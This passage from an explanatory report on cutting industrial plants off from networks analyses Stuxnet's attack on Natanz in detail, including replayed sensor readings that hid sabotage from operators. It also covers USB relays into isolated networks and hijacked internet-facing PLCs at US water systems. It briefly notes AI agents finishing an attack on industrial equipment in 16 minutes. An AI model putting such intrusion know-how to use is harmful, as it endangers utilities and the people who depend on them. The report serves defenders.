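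CISA tells operators to plan for losing the carrier's line, and encryption doesn't help when that happens. A water company with 200 pumping stations would then have to let each PLC run on its stored set points and send crews to the stations that need attention. How long the company could keep going would depend on the number of crews.

### Whether the decision comes in time

Isolation by trigger works only if staff notice the intruder, decide to act and cut the link before the attack is finished. Noticing is often the slowest part. In the SANS survey, organisations caught 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, down from about 50 percent the year before. Tosi's survey suggests that many operators overrate their ability to detect a breach. In it, 87 percent were confident of detecting a breach in the plant within a day, but only 16 percent based that confidence on continuous monitoring of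 the plant's network. Another 27 percent would rely on a technician noticing that something was wrong.

Two CISA tests published in August 2026 show how differently defenders can respond to similar attacks. CISA's red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission, used nearly identical methods on a water utility and a government body, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). At the utility, three employees clicked a malicious link, and the security team quarantined their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to Starks's *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026). The testers then had insiders give them access to another machine. From there they reached a gateway computer in the buffer zone next to the plant, where the defenders noticed them again and cut it off. The government body, whose alerts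 were buried among thousands of false alarms, never reacted.

Even the utility's times leave little margin against automated attacks. AI agents have completed a run against industrial equipment in 16 minutes, and one of the three quarantines took longer than that. Cutting off a whole plant is also a bigger decision than quarantining a laptop. Suppose an alert takes 10 minutes to reach an analyst, the analyst needs 30 minutes to find a manager and get approval, and a technician needs 15 minutes to pull the cables. The plant would be isolated after 55 minutes, 39 minutes after a 16-minute attack had ended.

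Owners can shorten the delay by authorising the operator on shift to start the early stages, putting the disconnect switch in the control room, or automating the disconnection. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 leaders, 15 percent said they contain incidents in minutes through automation, up from 10 percent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

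The problem with automatic disconnection is false alarms. The same survey put the average cost of unplanned downtime at $288,563 an hour, so a false alarm that stops production for 8 hours costs about $2.3 million. If a successful attack would stop production for 30 days, or 720 hours, and disconnecting would certainly prevent it, disconnecting reduces expected downtime whenever the chance of a real attack is above 8 in 720, or about 1.1 percent. If only one alert in thousands is real, a single alert falls well short of that threshold. But if the plant can keep producing while isolated, a false alarm costs far less, and the owner can justify disconnecting on much weaker evidence. Preparing the plant to run in isolation therefore lets the owner disconnect earlier as well as stay disconnected longer. Intruders can also exploit automatic disconnection by setting off the alarm to disrupt the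 plant.

Operators can also isolate their systems before anyone has found an intruder. CISA tells them to decide when to disconnect by following notices from CISA and their sector's federal agency, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*. This could work well if a war is visibly approaching, but it would do little against a criminal gang or an AI agent that targets a single plant without warning.

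Disconnection also doesn't remove what an intruder has already left inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objected in SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* that threats often move through trusted connections and stolen passwords "long before a crisis response begins". Cutting the return channel stops new instructions, but a program that already has its instructions can still carry them out. It could wait for a set date, or it could contact an outside server every hour and attack when the server stops responding, in which case disconnecting would trigger the attack.

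The Directorate anticipated this in its 2025 guidance, which lists malicious actions that "trigger after isolation occurs" among the reasons an operator must be able to rebuild. Operators should keep tested offline backups of firmware and settings, with spare equipment nearby. The backups must also predate the intrusion. If someone altered a controller's program a year ago and the company keeps only six months of backups, staff will restore the altered version. Rebuilding can also be slow. Hoffman reports in *Don't Just Detect, Restore* that almost 20 percent of industrial incidents in the 2025 SANS survey took more than a month to remediate.

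## Stuxnet: how it reached an isolated plant and what it did there

Stuxnet is the best-documented program to have attacked an isolated plant using only the instructions it carried. Its target was Natanz, the Iranian site where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has formally confirmed this.

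### The plant and its weak point

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor. The heavier uranium collects near the wall, so the plant can draw off gas that is richer in the lighter kind, which reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many in stages. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges in 15 stages formed a cascade.

Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that broke often. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), Iran accepted the losses because it could make centrifuges faster than they failed. A Cascade Protection System kept production going by using valves to cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so that staff could replace it. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others, so Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve that opened when the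 pressure passed a set point.

Siemens programmable controllers operated these valves. An older European installation with basically the same centrifuges ran without valves, as a photograph in Langner's paper shows. Iran had used software to make up for unreliable machinery, so anyone who controlled the software could break the machinery.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that tracks nuclear programmes. Iran had good reason to keep them offline, because the plant was at the centre of an international dispute and a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged some of the power supplies Iran bought for its pilot centrifuges. But Iran depended on outside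 engineers to install and program its equipment.

### Contractors, sticks and a possible courier

The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through project files, in which engineers store a controller's program and settings. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that its makers were developing it as early as November 2005 and that it was in circulation by November 2007. When an engineer opened an infected file in Siemens' software, Stuxnet infected the workstation, which then passed the attack code to the controllers. Langner thinks the attackers either infected an engineer's portable computer directly or passed on a file by USB stick. Either way, they needed someone who worked on the plant's controllers, whether or not that person knew what was happening.

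Two press investigations report that a courier working for an intelligence service carried Stuxnet into the plant. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who gathered information inside Natanz and later helped bring the program in on a USB stick. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, identified the courier as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, and linked the delivery to water pumps he had installed at the site.

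The two reports rely heavily on unnamed intelligence sources and disagree about the man's nationality and what he carried. The second report's pump is hard to reconcile with the published code, because the early version needed a Windows computer running Siemens' engineering software. But an engineer who installs pumps may well bring a laptop or a project file, so the report could still be right about the man even if it is wrong about the pump. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the antivirus company's February 2011 analysis, also allows for a willing or unwitting contractor or an insider, but labels its whole account of the attack as speculation based on the code.

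The route of the later versions is clearer. From June 2009, Stuxnet could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, even on computers without the engineering software. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, or never had it for the equipment they now wanted to attack.

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec didn't name the organisations, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did, after the company had collected more than 2,000 samples of its own. Four were engineering firms that worked on industrial automation: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. Kaspersky thinks the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, a centrifuge development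 site.

In the first of these infections, Stuxnet reached a computer at Foolad Technic about 12 hours after its makers had compiled it. Kaspersky considers that too soon for delivery by USB stick, though Symantec warns that wrongly set clocks could have distorted such times. If the times are right, the attackers probably infected the firm over a network, and someone later carried the program across the air gap at Natanz. Neither Kaspersky nor Symantec traced a copy into the plant, so it remains unknown which contractor brought it in.

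The same logs help explain how Stuxnet spread around the world. In March 2010 it infected Behpajooh, and a month later it passed to another network, which Kaspersky believes belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it reached thousands of systems within two or three months. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

Langner thinks Stuxnet spread this way because contractors took infected machines to their other customers, some of whom had linked distant offices through encrypted connections over the internet. Stuxnet could then cross continents without leaving a network its victims trusted. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz through an engineer's laptop. An infected controller held only the attack code, without the part that spread between computers, so it could not have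 infected a laptop.

### An attack that had to run by itself

Symantec concludes that Stuxnet's makers built everything needed for the sabotage into the program because they did not expect the computers that programmed the controllers to have internet access. On a contractor's office network, Stuxnet reported the names and addresses of infected machines to servers on the internet and could download new versions. Copies on the same local network also updated one another, so a newer copy that arrived on a USB stick could update older ones inside a plant. But nobody outside could steer an attack on a controller while it was happening.

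The makers therefore had to decide in advance what a remote intruder could have decided during the operation. First, the program had to recognise the right plant. It checked the type of controller and how the owner had configured it. Before attacking rotor speed, it also checked for enough frequency converters, the power supplies that set a motor's speed, from two particular manufacturers. On other equipment, the attack stayed dormant. This spared most of the infected companies physical damage that would have drawn attention to Stuxnet.

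The same precision made the attack fragile. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, which Langner says would have made the first attack useless. Albright and colleagues note that Iran also changed its suppliers of frequency converters, so some cascades may not have had enough of the right ones to trigger the second attack. A remote intruder could have noticed such changes and adapted, but Stuxnet's makers had to predict them or send a new version.

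The program also needed rules for when to start and stop each attack, and it applied them without anyone's approval at the time. The first attack began only under a combination of process conditions that might seldom occur, and it ended when readings from the centrifuges, probably of their vibration, showed enough stress. The second ran about once a month for a fixed time.

No one could cancel the attacks either, because the attackers had included no command to remove the attack code from an infected controller. Langner notes that they could have stopped adding new attack routines, but those already in place would have kept running until the plant's engineers reloaded the controllers from a clean computer. In August 2010 Iran's telecoms provider blocked the servers the attackers used, so they lost contact even with the infected office computers.

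The attackers did have one slow source of information about the results. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Natanz and reported every quarter how many cascades were running. Albright and colleagues used these reports to estimate the damage, and the attackers could have done the same. The attackers also released new versions in March and April 2010, which took 11 to 28 days to infect their first computers. They could therefore improve the next attack after a delay of months, but could not adjust one that was under way.

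### The attack on the valves

The first attack turned the Cascade Protection System against the centrifuges it was supposed to protect. Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's program and the wires that carried its signals, and passed every signal through unchanged until the attack began, so the plant ran normally.

When the right conditions arose, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop. The controller's own program kept running on these false readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and the software alarms also received the recording, so the plant appeared to operators to be running normally. Langner (2011) writes that he published this finding in November 2010 and that Symantec confirmed it the following February.

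Meanwhile, the code closed the valves on every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages of the cascade, where the enriched and depleted gas leaves. Fresh gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure, but they opened only when a separate pressure controller signaled them to. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers read any pressure as normal.

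The centrifuges ran at close to a vacuum, and even a moderate rise in pressure would have put extra strain on the rotors. If the pressure had reached about 100 millibar, a tenth of normal air pressure, the gas would have turned solid at room temperature and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. The code stopped well before that. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, in what would look like ordinary failures, because a sudden mass failure would have led Iran's engineers to the cause.

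Like the safety controllers in the Triton case, this protection system ran a program. The code could not have reached a hardwired pressure switch with its own sensor.

### The attack on rotor speed

The second attack, in the 2009 and 2010 versions, targeted the frequency converters. Albright and colleagues give the IR-1's nominal speed as about 1,064 revolutions a second, though Iran often ran it at 1,007 to reduce breakages. Stuxnet sent the converters commands to raise the speed to 1,410 for 15 minutes. An IR-1 rotor can withstand at most about 1,400 to 1,432 revolutions a second. At 1,410, the outward force on the rotor would have been 76 percent higher than at the nominal speed and 96 percent higher than at 1,007.

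About 27 days later the code sent a command to cut the speed to 2 revolutions a second, and about 50 minutes after that it sent another to return the speed to normal. As a rotor slows down and speeds up again, it passes through certain speeds at which it vibrates strongly and may break.

The centrifuges may never have reached either extreme. The code shows what speeds the attackers ordered, but not how quickly a heavy rotor full of gas could change speed. Albright and colleagues think 15 minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach full overspeed, although the speed they reached could still have destroyed them. They also suggest that the rotors may have lost fewer than 200 revolutions a second during the slowdown, whereas Langner assumes that they nearly stopped.

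The second attack suspended the controller's own program. Any screen that took its figures from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last speed stored there, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. The code also switched off the converters' own warnings. Many accounts say that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings in this attack, as it had in the first, but Langner says that it didn't and that the smaller controllers involved couldn't have run the recording code.

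This disguise was much cruder. Anyone in the hall who had taken off their ear protectors should have noticed the sound of dozens of machines slowing down and speeding up again. The protection system stayed active during the second attack and could have cut off broken centrifuges. Langner takes this as more evidence that the attackers did not want to destroy everything at once, because they could have disabled the protection system with a small piece of code they had already written.

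### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage is 1,000 centrifuges, a figure Albright and colleagues derived from the IAEA's reports. Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009, so the loss was between 11 and 12 percent.

Most of the trouble was in one part of the plant, module A26. Twelve of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, which together held 1,804 centrifuges. The estimate of 1,000 replacements is lower, so it does not count every disconnected centrifuge as broken.

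Officials close to the IAEA said up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a year even without Stuxnet. For 8,692 machines, that is up to about 870 a year, or 217 a quarter. If Iran lost 1,000 in one quarter, it lost more than four times that quarterly figure.

That makes an unusual cause likely but doesn't identify it. Albright and colleagues considered a batch of badly made parts, but this would not explain why the machines ran for months before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for. The strongest link between Stuxnet and the centrifuges is that its code contained the IR-1's nominal speed and a maximum close to its breaking point. President Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of Iran's nuclear agency said staff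 had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

The same institute soon became more confident. Albright and Stricker write in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that the attack "likely destroyed" 1,000 centrifuges and that Iran had largely recovered. Iran also temporarily stopped enriching uranium in November 2010 without giving a reason. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) raised Stuxnet as a possible cause, but Iran may equally have been cleaning its computers.

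### Whether it slowed Iran down

Natanz's output of enriched uranium rose significantly during the worst months of breakage, between November 2009 and February 2010, and then held steady for many months. Albright and colleagues note that output remained far below what the centrifuges should have achieved, and that after February Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of product. Stuxnet may have caused this inefficiency, but they could not establish that it did.

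Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may have benefited Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that she found many claims that Stuxnet had crippled the programme but little verifiable evidence. According to HuffPost UK's *Stuxnet Virus May Have Improved Iran's Ability To Enrich Uranium*, the attack may have helped Iran by prompting it to strengthen its security.

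Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, takes a middle position. The Cato Institute quotes his judgement that Stuxnet produced, at best, "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The institute adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Langner estimates that the attack set the programme back by two years, but gives no calculation in his paper.

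The stockpile figures cannot settle the dispute, because a stockpile grows whenever a plant produces more than it uses, however badly the plant runs. Settling it would require knowing how much Iran would have produced without the attack, and nobody outside Iran knows how many more centrifuges it would have fed with gas. Barzashka is right that the damage was smaller than early reports suggested. Her stronger claim, that Iran gained overall, depends on Iran having made improvements it would not otherwise have made, which is as hard to show as Langner's estimate of two years.

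Spare centrifuges also limited Stuxnet's effect. Langner writes that Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve. Few power stations or waterworks hold more spare pumps or turbines than they use, so damage on this scale would hurt them far more.

### What the gap cost the attackers

The attackers needed the same five things as any intruder. The air gap made four of them harder to get.

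| Requirement | How the attackers met it | What the gap added |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Contractors' computers, project files, USB sticks | Someone had to carry the program inside |
| Return channel | None to the controllers, so the program carried its instructions | No trial and error, and no way to call it off |
| Information | Plant plans and settings collected beforehand | All of it had to be ready before release |
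| Knowledge | Specialists in centrifuges and controllers, and probably a test plant | The attack had to work without adjustment |
| Equipment able to cause the effect | Valves and drives that Iran had put under computer control | Nothing |

The attackers knew which sensors and valves the plant had and how their controllers worked together. They apparently also knew which frequency converters it used, although the IAEA's inspectors did not. Langner argues that nobody could have learned all this from network traffic at Natanz. Symantec suggests that an insider stole the plans or an earlier program collected them, and later versions of Stuxnet did copy details of controller projects from the firms they infected. Some of the information was public, because Iranian television had shown the control room's screens, and Langner could work out the layout of the cascades from them.

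The attackers also had to rehearse. Symantec supposes that they built a copy of the control system with the same controllers and attached devices. Langner says they must also have tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, since empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. He infers this from the complexity of the code, and no published document confirms it. But the inference is reasonable, because the attackers could not watch the first attack and correct their mistakes.

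At least two years passed between the first signs of Stuxnet's development in November 2005 and the earliest version known to have circulated, and the second attack appeared about 19 months later. The air gap accounted for only part of the development cost. Langner estimates that well over half went into disguising the sabotage as ordinary breakdowns. An attacker who did not care about being noticed could have saved most of that money, even against an isolated plant.

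The need to cross the gap also helped expose the operation. In 2007 someone uploaded a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus programs. That version spread so narrowly and looked so much like a normal project file that nobody recognised it for about six years. The later versions had to reach the plant by spreading on their own. They used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, and spread to computers around the world. VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet about a year after the first of these versions appeared.

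By then the damage at Natanz had probably happened. The gap had delayed the attackers and made the attack harder, but it had no effect on the code once the code was on a controller. Comparing the controllers' programs with trusted copies might not have helped either, because Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone using an infected workstation. An engineer would have needed to make the comparison from a clean computer. Langner says a search for one file name on the engineering workstations would have revealed the infection, but before 2010 nobody knew what to search for.

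### Which costs came from scarce expertise

Symantec guesses that five to ten core developers may have needed six months for the later version, not counting testers and managers. That is only two and a half to five person-years of work. The hard part was finding people who understood both Siemens controllers and centrifuge physics, and others who could discover new flaws in Windows. This would be less difficult if better tools or AI agents made such expertise easy to obtain.

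Langner believes that attacks like Stuxnet will become easier. An expert is needed only to find a plant's weak point and design the attack, and a software team can then build it into a tool for less skilled people. He adds that control engineers are often poorly paid, so an attacker could hire them, and that power stations and chemical plants use similar equipment from a few manufacturers, so most of what someone learns about one plant applies to the next. Lindsay, by contrast, concludes from Stuxnet that the complexity of building such a weapon makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally assume.

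Lindsay and Langner are partly talking about different targets. Lindsay's point fits Natanz, a secret plant with an unusual process, attacked by people who wanted to stay hidden, while Langner's fits a standard waterworks and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

Other requirements did not depend on expertise. The attackers needed facts found only in the plant's documents or known only to its staff, and a contractor who would visit the site. They also needed two companies' signing certificates. Symantec suspects that someone physically entered the companies' offices to steal them. If Langner is right about the test cascade, the attackers also needed centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, which very few people can obtain. More skill might have reduced the testing, but a model of the plant would still have required measurements from real machines.

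The effort needed to prepare such an attack protects unusual plants more than common ones. An attacker who wanted to flood a pumping station like Winnipeg's could buy the same model of controller and rehearse with a tank of water. The station's settings and a way to get the program inside would still be hard to obtain, although the settings might be in a contractor's project files.

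## Other intrusions: which crossed a gap and which found a connection

Stuxnet is one of the few known intrusions that both crossed an air gap and damaged machinery. The security company ESET (2021) surveyed 17 malware toolkits built for isolated networks and found that all of them were for spying. The attackers who stopped pumps and opened valves in 2025 and 2026 mostly reached equipment that its owners had left connected to the internet.

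| Case | Isolated? | Route in | Return channel | Physical effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.BTZ, US military, 2008 | Classified networks were | USB stick | By stick | None known | Built to spy |
| ESET's 17 toolkits, Agent.BTZ included | Yes | USB sticks | By stick; outward only in about half | Sabotage in at least one case | Nearly all only spied |
| GoldenJackal, an embassy and a government body, 2019–2024 | Yes | Sticks from infected online PCs | Two-way, by stick | None known | Built to spy |
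| Havex, industrial firms, 2013–2014 | Mostly unknown | Tampered vendor software | Internet, where a connection existed | None known | Only collected information |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | No | Online control panel, weak password | Yes | Valve open for four hours | Size of the valve |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | No | Internet-facing firewalls | Yes | Remote control lost | Sites kept generating without it |
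| US controllers, from March 2026 | No | Internet-facing PLCs | Yes | Disruption in a few cases | Little public detail |
| US water systems, July 2026 | No | Internet-facing PLCs, mostly on cellular modems | Yes | Stopped pumps, lost pressure, flooding | Stored water and manual operation |
| British generator, July 2026 | Apparently not | Reportedly a poorly secured PLC | Unknown | Four-day shutdown, according to the press | Small site |
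| Volt Typhoon, US utilities | No | Mostly flaws in internet-facing devices | Yes | None known | The intruders have only waited so far |

### USB sticks as a two-way link

Agent.BTZ was a worm that spread on USB sticks. In 2008 someone plugged an infected stick into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the worm spread to both classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed this two years later. The Pentagon took about 14 months to remove the worm and banned USB sticks for more than a year. Some researchers attribute it to Turla, a Russian-speaking spy group, but ESET notes that others aren't convinced.

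The 17 toolkits ESET examined all ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap, though some appeared 15 years apart. At least one, presumably Stuxnet, could also be used for sabotage. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from it. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws involving shortcut files in a decade.

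Only well-organised groups, many of them linked to states, had built such toolkits. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* names DarkHotel, Tropic Trooper and Sednit. Western governments tie Sednit to Russian military intelligence. Most toolkits relied on a second infected computer with internet access. It put malware on a USB stick and later sent out the data the stick brought back. In the rarer cases with no online computer, ESET infers that someone on site prepared the stick and collected the results.

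About half of the toolkits could only send data out. They carried instructions that the intruders could not change, usually to find and copy certain files. The others could also receive commands, though most accepted only a few, such as running a program stored on the stick.

GoldenJackal, a spy group with no known sponsor, built a two-way link of this kind. ESET found its tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. It later found a newer set at a government organisation in the European Union, which the group attacked repeatedly from May 2022 to March 2024. At the embassy, the link probably worked in four steps:

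1. Someone plugged a stick into an infected PC with internet access, and a worm copied itself to the stick together with a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer.
2. The stick went to an isolated PC, where a user clicked on what looked like a folder and started the malware. GoldenDealer wrote a description of the PC to the stick, including its users and installed programs.
3. When the stick returned to the online PC, GoldenDealer sent the description to the intruders' server, and the server replied with programs for the isolated machine.
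4. On the stick's next visit to the isolated PC, GoldenDealer ran those programs without any click.

ESET never found the worm or the component that copied stolen files to the stick. It inferred that both existed from how the other parts worked and from the group's later tools. It also couldn't establish how GoldenJackal first infected the online PC.

A USB stick can therefore provide a return channel, but a slow one. Suppose an employee carries the stick in across the gap on one working day and back out on the next. The intruders receive a description of the isolated PC on the second day, send in a program tailored to it on the third, and get the results on the fourth. Each further command and its answer take two days, so intruders who needed 20 attempts to learn how a pump responds would wait 40 working days, or eight weeks. The same attempts might take an hour over a network.

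A plant can break this relay by keeping a second stick inside for approved files. Malware in the plant then has no stick to carry its reports out, unless the intruders have also infected the checking station. The first infection can still happen, but the intruders get no more feedback than Stuxnet's makers had.

### Havex and the vendors' websites

In 2013 and 2014 intruders broke into the websites of several industrial equipment makers and replaced software installers with copies that also contained the Havex malware. Engineers who downloaded and installed an update infected their own computers. Havex then searched the local network for OPC servers, which let programs from different manufacturers exchange plant data, and sent what it found to servers on the internet. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over the campaign.

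An air gap would have stopped those reports but not necessarily the infection. An engineer at an isolated plant could have downloaded the installer in the office, scanned it with antivirus software that didn't yet detect Havex, and carried it in. Comparing the file with a checksum on the vendor's website would not have helped much, because whoever replaced the installer could have replaced the checksum too. A digital signature is a better test, as long as the vendor keeps its signing key off the web server.

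Havex collected information that could help with a later attack, but nobody has reported physical damage from it. The case shows that a single supplier can give attackers a way into many plants at once, including some whose owners guard their own connections well.

### A dam in Norway and power sites in Poland

In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in western Norway and left it open for about four hours. They had found its control panel on the internet, protected by a weak password. The valve released about 500 litres a second more than the required minimum, or 7.2 million litres in all. The extra flow was about 2.5 percent of the 20,000 or so litres a second that the riverbed below could carry. Norway's domestic security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

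The valve was fully open, so the intruders could not increase the flow beyond what its size allowed. At a dam where the same panel controlled the main floodgates, intruders with that password could have endangered people downstream.

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was more ambitious. Poland's national computer emergency team counted at least 30 wind and solar farms among the targets, and CPO Magazine also lists a large combined heat and power plant. The intruders entered the farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls and destroyed the software on devices that linked the farms to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but they kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program that would have wiped the computers.

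The Polish farms kept running because their local equipment didn't need instructions from outside. That limited the immediate damage, but a grid operator that can't monitor or control 30 sites has fewer ways to respond if something else fails. Staff also had to repair or replace the damaged devices on site because the intruders had ruined the software that would normally accept a remote fix.

### Controllers that hand over their own programs

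Iranian-affiliated intruders have disrupted controllers at US utilities and local governments since at least March 2026, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA and other agencies. The agencies published it in April and expanded it on 22 July. By then the targets included controllers from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens.

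The intruders rented servers abroad, installed the manufacturers' own programming software on them and connected to PLCs that were reachable from the internet. They copied the project files from the controllers, changed or deleted parts of their logic, and altered the figures on operators' screens. In one case they also installed remote-access software on victims' modems, which gave them another way back in.

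At one site the intruders loaded a project file that still ran the process but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. Those changes would not have affected a relief valve or a float switch wired directly to a pump. The agencies don't say whether the sites had such devices, and they report disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases".

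An exposed controller can give an intruder nearly everything that Stuxnet's makers had to collect beforehand. Its internet connection provides the way in and the return channel, its wiring to the pumps provides the equipment, and its project file provides much of the information about the process. The file usually doesn't show how thick a pipe is or whether a vessel has a relief valve, so an intruder who wants to break something still has to find that out. An intruder who only wants to stop the process can do it with much less information.

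Such an intrusion can take little skill. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers, many of them in waterworks. The group exploited default or missing passwords, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the intruders made the machines at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, display anti-Israel messages.

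For Rockwell controllers, the agencies repeat the usual advice to turn the key switch to Run. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) adds that staff should check the program first, because Run mode also locks in any malicious changes an intruder has already made.

### Thirty water systems in two days

Hackers attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that investigators had confirmed malicious activity at each of them, though this did not always affect the water supply. By 30 July the FBI and EPA had reports of similar attacks from at least seven states, and TechRadar later reported at least 12. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted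 in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems that month.

The intruders connected to Rockwell MicroLogix controllers over the internet, set new passwords and changed the controllers' network addresses. Operators could then no longer monitor or control the equipment. Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and CISA (2026) reports that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water.

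A changed address affected operators much like an unplanned disconnection, and the utilities that could work without their control network fared best. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports that staff in South St. Paul switched to manual operation and the water supply was not interrupted. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews ran the system until they restored communications by Tuesday afternoon.

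In Braham, a town of about 1,700, the intruders shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower, which typically holds about two days' supply. Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, the mayor told CBS News. A town with a nearly empty tower, or without a clean backup, would have had much less time to spare.

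Many of the controllers had a cellular modem wired directly to them. Contractors had sometimes installed these modems without recording them, so the utilities' routine scans didn't cover them. CISA therefore tells even well-run utilities to check their outside connections again. The FBI and EPA say that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. This may help explain how the intruders hit so many towns in two days, since a method that worked against one of a contractor's customers would probably work against the others.

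Exposed controllers of this kind are still easy to find. Securin, a security firm, counted 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers reachable online, according to TechRadar, and other research found that about seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks. Taking a controller offline costs little compared with a data diode, but the utility must then send staff to sites it used to check from an office, or build a secure gateway for remote access.

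It is not certain who carried out the July attacks. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible, several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). CBS News reported that investigators were also considering whether someone had tried to make the attack look Iranian. By 12 August the government had not named a culprit, and neither Iran nor its best-known hacking groups had claimed responsibility, according to McLaughlin.

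### The British generator

British newspapers reported in August 2026 that Iran-linked hackers had stopped a power plant for four days in July. The government's energy department confirmed much less, telling The Irish Times (*Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026) that the incident affected a "small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider energy system at risk. The NCSC had reportedly received no outage reports from regulated power station operators, which suggests that the site was too small to fall under those regulations.

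The length of the shutdown and the link to Iran come from press reports. SecurityWeek found that most coverage relied on the Telegraph's original story and that official bodies had released almost no information. The government took the matter seriously enough to brief energy company chiefs on protecting their equipment, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

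An expert quoted by Security Magazine said the intruders had reportedly used a PLC without basic protections, perhaps one that ran a supporting system such as a well or a water tank. Losing the water could stop the plant even if nobody touched the turbine or boiler controls. If that is what happened, a barrier around the main control system would have protected the machinery but not the electricity supply. The owner would have needed to protect every system the plant can't run without.

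### Intruders who wait

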